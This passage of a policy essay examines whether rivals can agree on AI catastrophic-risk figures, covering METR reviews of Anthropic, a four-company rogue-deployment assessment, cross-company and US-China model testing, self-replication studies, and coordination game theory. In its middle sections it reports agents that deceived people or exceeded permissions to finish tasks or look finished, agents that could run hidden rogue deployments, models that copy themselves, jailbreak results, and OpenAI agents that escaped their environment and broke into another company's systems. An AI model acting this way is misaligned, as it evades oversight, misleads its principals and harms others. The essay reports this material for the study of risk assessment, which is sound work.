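METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. Because part of the evidence was METR's own, its acceptance is stronger support than an endorsement of Anthropic's reasoning would have been. However, METR did not derive a probability, so this was a review rather than a recalculation.

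METR has also reviewed two parts of the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review of the misalignment section, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions during the company's checks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The two organizations could agree about the level of risk and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

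### A number for acceleration

The November investigation behind that second review produced a number for the speed of progress but not for the risk. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

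About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its technical description of Claude Opus 5.5. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimate was fairly close to METR's, but METR was working from Anthropic's records, including its training data and its forecasts for a future model. If those records were misleading, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

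The answer was not obvious even with those records. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" with a specific multiple. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, read the public report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not seen the confidential version.

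METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the limit, so neither reading is unreasonable. The choice of baseline could also change the answer. Mowshowitz cites a central estimate of about 1.9 times, just under the limit. But if AI had already sped up research by 10% during METR's comparison period, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as with no help from AI, just over the limit. Informed people still disagree about whether this quantity exceeds the limit, even though it is unusually well defined and was measured with generous access to one company's data.

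### One assessor, four companies

METR has also assessed several competitors at once, in a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it was using internally, including the model's written reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about how its staff used AI agents and how it monitored those agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be published, and then wrote one public report on the industry.

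METR assessed whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

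The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as though they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality.

METR did not attach probabilities to these conclusions, so they are hard to use as Tegmark intended. As with Anthropic's verbal ratings, two companies could interpret "plausibly" as very different probabilities, and each could cite METR in support. METR might reasonably answer that a number would have implied false precision.

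A single assessor avoids some of the problems of comparing separate calculations because it can apply the same definitions to every company, whereas Oak Ridge and the reactor industry used different ones. But if METR's tests missed a dangerous ability, they would probably have missed it in all four companies' models. The companies also learned little about one another, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

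METR was candid about the arrangement's weaknesses. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether others took part and dropped out. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because it depends on good relations with the companies. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator is the more dependent side in this relationship.

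METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its deep investigation that November covered only Anthropic.

### Closer access and doubts about independence

By then, the terms of access had changed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand the removal of certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

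Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. These concerns give a competitor, and especially a foreign government, a reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic. They don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its May review was critical.

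Better access alone also won't make different evaluators' results comparable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference that reviewers often use inconsistent methods, according to EconoTimes. She added that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and honestly report different abilities.

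Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She wants evaluators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views without relying on the evaluators' judgment.

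Cotra's proposal would greatly help independent recalculation. Companies face social and legal obstacles to sharing detailed information privately with competitors, so they learn about each other mostly from what they publish. Published evidence would also let a skeptical scientist in another country redo the analysis. Cotra concedes that there are limits. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in August 2026, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

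### Testing a competitor's model

Companies have occasionally tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on August 27. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes.

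Both companies published findings favorable to their competitor, which made the results more believable. Each also used tests the other had not designed, so it had a chance of finding problems the developer had missed. But they measured behavior in particular situations. Neither tried to calculate the probability of losing control, and neither saw the other's unreleased models or internal monitoring.

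The exchange took place despite a commercial dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although it said it would still allow access for safety tests. Competitors can evidently cooperate in this way during other disputes, at least when they work under the same legal system and either can stop cooperating at any time.

Governments have also tested models together. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean scientists tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even though the three governments were on good terms and the tests covered ordinary abilities, such as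 general knowledge.

### Tests between the United States and China

The US government has tested Chinese models without China's participation. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's rules, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

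DeepSeek had published its own safety assessment of the original R1 in *Nature* that month. It described the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It rated the safety as superior with the company's filtering system added.

These assessments could both be roughly right, even though they sound contradictory, because they covered different versions of R1 and compared them with different American models. DeepSeek's more favorable rating also applied to the model with its filters, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. Before comparing risk estimates for a model like this, two governments would have to agree whether to assess the company's service or the downloadable file.

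The American evaluation was also easy for Chinese readers to dismiss. Besides testing the models' security, it compared their prices and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be accurate, but the department that published them was also promoting American products.

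Chinese scientists have made their own assessments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis that rated recent models green, yellow or red. Green meant that routine precautions were enough, yellow meant that stronger safeguards were needed, and red meant that developers should suspend work. The laboratory rated no model red. It rated most models green for self-replication and strategic deception, although it rated some reasoning models yellow.

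Careful tests of whether AI can copy itself have reached very different conclusions. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. A model from Meta created a working copy of itself in 50% of the trials, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba did so in 90%. The following April, Britain's AI Security Institute concluded from its own set of tests, RepliBench, that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

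The conclusions probably differ because the teams tested different parts of the event tree. Fudan measured one late branch. Its models already had access to their own files and a computer to run them on, so they only had to make a working copy. The British institute's RepliBench covered most of the path, which also includes harder steps such as obtaining money and computing power and getting the files out of a developer's systems. The scientists' nationality does not explain the difference, because the Shanghai laboratory's conclusion was closer to the British one.

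These models are now long out of date, so the percentages are not a sound basis for estimating today's risk. But FRI's worried and skeptical forecasters wanted outside evaluators to judge self-replication more than any other ability, and by April 2025 they could have found competent evaluators to support either answer.

### International panels

Neither of the main international scientific efforts has produced a common estimate. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report gives no probability for loss of control. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

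The United Nations General Assembly created a separate panel of 40 scientists in August 2025. Its job is to summarize existing research, not conduct its own, so it can report a probability only if somebody else has calculated one. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, which will make it easier for American officials to dismiss its reports.

Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree on what AI systems should never do. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They could agree on this without settling how likely a violation was, but they were speaking for themselves and not for their governments.

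An essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is stronger evidence of official Chinese concern. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

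The essay shows that the party is willing to publish such a warning under its own name, but not that Chinese officials have calculated the risk or would accept an American calculation. There appears to be no joint American and Chinese estimate of the probability of losing control of AI.

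## Does an agreed figure change what rivals do?

If the United States and China, or two AI companies, calculated the same probability, Tegmark would expect their consensus to create the political will for safety rules. But each would still have to decide whether to slow down, and that decision depends less on the total risk than on how much its own choice would change that risk.

### Agreeing on 10% and carrying on

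Suppose two leading companies agree that the chance of permanently losing control of AI in the next decade is 10% if both continue, 8% if only one stops and 1% if both stop. Each would lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe, so each percentage point of risk costs it $20 billion. A company that stops alone loses its lead, worth $100 billion, to its competitor. If both stop, neither gains on the other, but each gives up $60 billion in profits. The table shows the results for one company, in billions of dollars.

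| What happens | Commercial gain or loss | Expected cost of catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| It stops, its competitor continues | −100 | −160 | −260 |
| It continues, its competitor stops | +100 | −160 | −60 |
| Both stop | −60 | −20 | −80 |

The companies agree completely about the risk, but this doesn't change what they do. Each does better by continuing whether the other continues (−200 instead of −260) or stops (−60 instead of −80), so both continue, although they would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

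A mutual pause would leave each company $120 billion better off than racing, but each could gain another $20 billion by secretly continuing. Inspections can remove that temptation. This example assumes that inspectors who catch a company cheating do so before it gains anything, and that its competitor then resumes work too. A cheating company would lose $200 billion if caught and $60 billion if not, compared with $80 billion if it kept the agreement. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if the chance of being caught is more than one in seven.

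A higher figure could also change the outcome. If the companies recalculate and agree that all three risks are twice as high, a company whose competitor stops will want to stop too, because it would now lose more than it gained by continuing alone. Stopping alone is still slightly worse than racing, so each needs to be confident that the other will stop, but if they are confident, neither has a reason to cheat. If all three risks are three times as high, each company should stop whatever the other does.

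With these payoffs, the situation changes when the total risk passes about 11%, and again at 25%. Two companies that both estimated the risk at 5% to 30% would agree with each other but not know which situation they were in.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a formal model of competing developers, has a similar structure. In the model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

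Companies can also agree on the total risk but disagree about marginal risk. Each might believe that it is the more careful developer and that, if it stopped, its reckless competitor would take the lead, raising the risk from 10% to 12%. Both would then see stopping alone as dangerous as well as expensive. To expose this disagreement, they would have to calculate the risk for each combination of choices, including the ones they don't expect to make.

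The example also assumes that each company counts only its own losses. If a catastrophe is valued at $100 trillion, as in an earlier example, reducing its probability by two percentage points is worth $2 trillion, which would easily justify stopping alone. A government that counts its citizens' losses may therefore have reason to act on a figure that a company would ignore.

### Ten players and a spinning wheel

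Economists have tested whether groups act together when they know they face a common danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum.

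In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Each player finished with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody gave any. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

Other groups knew only a range for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), for the loss (€10 to €20), or for both. After they contributed, a volunteer spun a computerized wheel to determine the unknown values.

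| What was uncertain | Average group contribution | Groups that reached safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold gave enough to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. Their risk was still between 80% and 93%, and the spin of the wheel resulted in catastrophe for all four.

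These players all knew the same odds, and anyone could work out that contributing 150 chips would leave a 50% chance of catastrophe. They still failed, even though they had the kind of agreed probability that Tegmark wants rivals to calculate.

The reason is the effect of a single chip. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have given 135, a player who gives 14 chips instead of 15 saves €1 and loses at least €15. Uncertainty about the damage barely changes this, because the missing chip still triggers a loss of at least €10. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1/R. With a loss of €15, its value to the player who buys it is

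€15 / R + €0.05

With a range of 100 chips, this comes to €0.20, much less than the €1 price of an expensive chip. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so uncertainty about the threshold turned the game into a prisoners' dilemma in which each player wants the others to buy the expensive chips.

When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal rose to 166 chips, but 82% of players gave less than they had pledged.

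By the same formula, buying the last expensive chip pays only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of ten groups reached safety. When it was between 145 and 155, four did, and each of the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was between 140 and 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. Since cooperation failed with a range of only 20 chips, halving the range from 200 to 100 would presumably have achieved nothing.

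Barrett explains the theory behind the successes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When players know where the threshold is and have much to gain by avoiding it, the threat of catastrophe deters them from breaking an agreement, so they don't need any other punishment. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI, which might be the capability at which people can no longer control a system. Two companies that agree on a 10% risk are like players who know the odds on the wheel. They would be better off if their calculations also showed, within a narrow range, which systems were too dangerous to build.

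Students playing once for a few euros are a rough guide to companies or governments. Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate, which should make cooperation easier. On the other hand, no player in these experiments could overtake the others by refusing to cooperate. Even an uncertain threshold may help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes earlier research in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

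### When information speeds up a race

To recalculate the risk from a competitor's models, a company needs evidence of what those models can do. That evidence also reveals who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous.

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Each can save a month by skipping some safety tests, but the added danger costs the company that skips them the equivalent of $30 billion. There is a one-in-three chance that the companies are level; otherwise, one is so far ahead that a month makes no difference. If they are level, skipping the tests raises a company's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever its rival does, a gain worth $50 billion.

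If neither knows who is ahead, skipping the tests is worth only a third as much, about $17 billion, so both run them. If they learn they are level, both skip the tests, so sharing information has made the race more dangerous.

The result depends on the cost of the added danger. If it were only $10 billion, companies that didn't know their positions would always skip the tests, while informed ones would skip them only when they were level, so information would make the race safer. Between $17 billion and $50 billion, information makes the race more dangerous. Above $50 billion, companies always run the tests, whether or not they know their positions.

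People in a laboratory race also seem to pay more attention to their position than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The experimenters varied the maximum risk, but unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition, not on the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. In this game, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Rivals might behave differently, though not necessarily more carefully, if one player's unsafe choice could ruin everyone.

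*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, and finds that certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages both to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither state is sure that anyone can win. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable in the model even when the states expect less harm from loss of control.

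This matters for Tegmark's proposal because a risk figure can rise for different reasons. The earlier ten-year estimate of 18% combined a 90% risk from superintelligence with a one-in-five chance that anybody would build it. If new calculations showed that superintelligence was certain to arrive within ten years, the estimate would rise to 90%. The danger would look five times greater, but so would the chance of gaining the advantage that superintelligence offers. Two governments that made this calculation together might become both more frightened and more eager to race.

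### Five models of the ozone layer

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a more encouraging case. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By early 1987 governments were negotiating limits on CFCs, but European and American delegates left a February meeting in Vienna with quite different predictions of how fast the ozone would disappear. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), feared that governments would use the scientific debate as an excuse to do nothing.

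The American delegation had brought an analysis based on a single simplified model, and other delegations could not judge how reliable it was. UNEP therefore invited seven scientists from the United States, Britain, Belgium and Norway to Würzburg, in West Germany, on April 9 and 10. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) describes how they compared five models using the same emissions scenarios.

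The models' predictions were within a factor of two of each other. They predicted that the world would lose between 6.1% and 10.2% of its ozone by 2050 if most developed countries froze their use of the two main chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12, but other emissions kept growing. A true global freeze on a longer list of chemicals would keep the loss below 2%.

The scientists warned against reading too much into this agreement, because the models treated atmospheric chemistry in similar ways and could all be wrong for the same reason. Three of the five models were American, and one of those was a simplified version of another. The five did not include a model that Britain was developing in Cambridge, which a minister told Parliament about that March (Hansard, 1987).

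Negotiators met again in Geneva at the end of April. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records Tolba telling them that nobody could any longer oppose regulation on the ground of scientific dissent. The argument moved to the scenarios, with European manufacturers questioning the American projections of how fast use of the chemicals would grow, and how much of it took place in developing countries. These were reasonable questions, since UNEP found in an addendum to the Würzburg report that future ozone loss depended strongly on current emissions from developing countries, and tested shares of both 10% and 25%. Japan complained that UNEP had not invited it to Würzburg, and said its own expert would have to examine the report carefully.

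### Which chemicals, and why

The Würzburg comparison gave negotiators a reason to control more than CFC-11 and CFC-12. The models showed that chlorine would continue to build up if use of CFC-113 kept growing, and that bromine compounds called halons could add to the damage. In Geneva, delegates reached a general consensus on freezing all three CFCs, although the European Community cautioned that its proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. The delegates left the halons and two less common CFCs for later. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted that September, covered all five CFCs and three halons.

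Scientists also gave the negotiators a way to compare the chemicals. They estimated that a kilogram of one halon would destroy about ten times as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11, while a kilogram of CFC-113 would destroy about 0.8 times as much. Delegates could then discuss a combined limit instead of a separate one for each chemical.

The longer list was only partly due to the comparison, because the United States was already asking for controls on halons. The comparison probably did more to weaken the case for delay than to create the desire for a treaty.

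Much of that desire came from industry. The American company DuPont had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began their own evaluation in June 1986. They found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont's managers accepted the result, and in September the company announced its support for international limits.

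DuPont had a reason to want a low estimate, but it calculated a high one and acted on it. This is only limited evidence for the value of recalculation. Steed and McFarland had used models and assumptions similar to those in an international report from the year before, so their work was not very independent. DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept the result. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were no longer very profitable, the company expected strict American regulation if it did nothing, and it had already identified possible substitutes. These would sell for five to ten times as much, but few customers would buy them unless an international limit made CFCs harder to get.

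DuPont's European competitors suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted only limits that let production keep growing. So although DuPont had done the calculation and changed its position, it could not easily persuade its rivals that the calculation was the reason.

Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. Much of the political pressure came from the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which the models had failed to predict. British scientists reported it in 1985, when about 40% of the ozone there was disappearing every spring. "The hole changed everything," Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The hole's cause was still in dispute when governments signed the treaty.

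The five models also turned out to be too optimistic. In March 1988, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, a scientific panel reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3% of its ozone. Under the limited freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the Würzburg models had predicted a global loss of 1.7 to 3.3% by 2020. Past losses in one hemisphere are not strictly comparable to predicted losses worldwide, but the damage was clearly occurring decades earlier than predicted.

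The treaty survived this error because governments had agreed to review it regularly. In 1990 they replaced its 50% cut in CFC production with a complete phase-out by 2000. An AI treaty could include similar reviews, but they would help only with errors that people noticed before losing control.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such restrictions can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a situation where each country wants to join as long as the others do. In the example of the two AI companies, a penalty of just over $20 billion for continuing alone, perhaps imposed through restrictions on buying chips, would have the same effect even if the risk figure stayed the same.

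AI companies have less to gain from a pause than DuPont had from a ban on CFCs. DuPont could give up a marginal product and sell a more expensive one. A leading AI developer would give up its most valuable work and has no obvious substitute to sell to the same customers. If regulation rewarded systems that people could reliably control, the companies best at building them might support it because, like DuPont, they could profit from selling the replacement.

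### A model from outside the talks

Negotiators can also use a single calculation that neither side made. During the United Nations talks on the law of the sea in the 1970s, governments argued over how much companies should pay an international authority to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted large payments, while industrial countries wanted to protect the companies' profits. Researchers at MIT had built a computer model of what such a mine would cost and earn, and both sides came to accept it as a shared reference.

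A model like this lets each side test its own proposals without trusting the other's accountants. Suppose a delegation wants a mining company to pay $50 million five years before the mine earns anything. If the company needs a return of 15% a year, that fee burdens it as much as $100 million paid once the mine is running. A delegation that only wants revenue might prefer to ask for $80 million at that later point, which would suit both sides better.

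The MIT model had the advantage of coming from outside the negotiations. But a mistake in it would have misled everyone equally, so it did not give the protection that independent recalculation does. It also dealt with costs and prices, which are much easier to estimate than the chance of losing control of AI.

According to the publisher's description of *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984), negotiators reached a sophisticated agreement on the finances of mining, but the United States then rejected the results of the negotiations. A shared model could help delegates agree on payments but could not make a government want the treaty.

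### Companies that want someone else to stop them

In September 2026, people at leading AI companies publicly described a problem much like the one the two companies face in the example. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Hubinger wrote, in the post that gave his estimate of more than 10%, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

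Pachocki and Hubinger had not calculated a common figure, but both thought the danger was serious enough to worry about the pace of AI development. Their companies kept racing. This is some evidence that rivals need more than a shared figure to agree, although a well-supported figure might still persuade people outside the companies.

The companies can slow down alone to some extent. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It did not wait for its competitors or for an agreed probability. But a partial pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

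Companies' calls for outside restraint also mean little unless they accept that restraint when it comes. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Audits would provide some of the checking that a mutual pause needs, so a company's position on them is better evidence of its intentions than its warnings are.

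The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a different reason for carrying on. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His argument is about what China will do and doesn't dispute anyone's estimate of the risk, so a better estimate would not address it. To accept a pause, he would need to believe that China would stop too, and to have some way of checking that it had.
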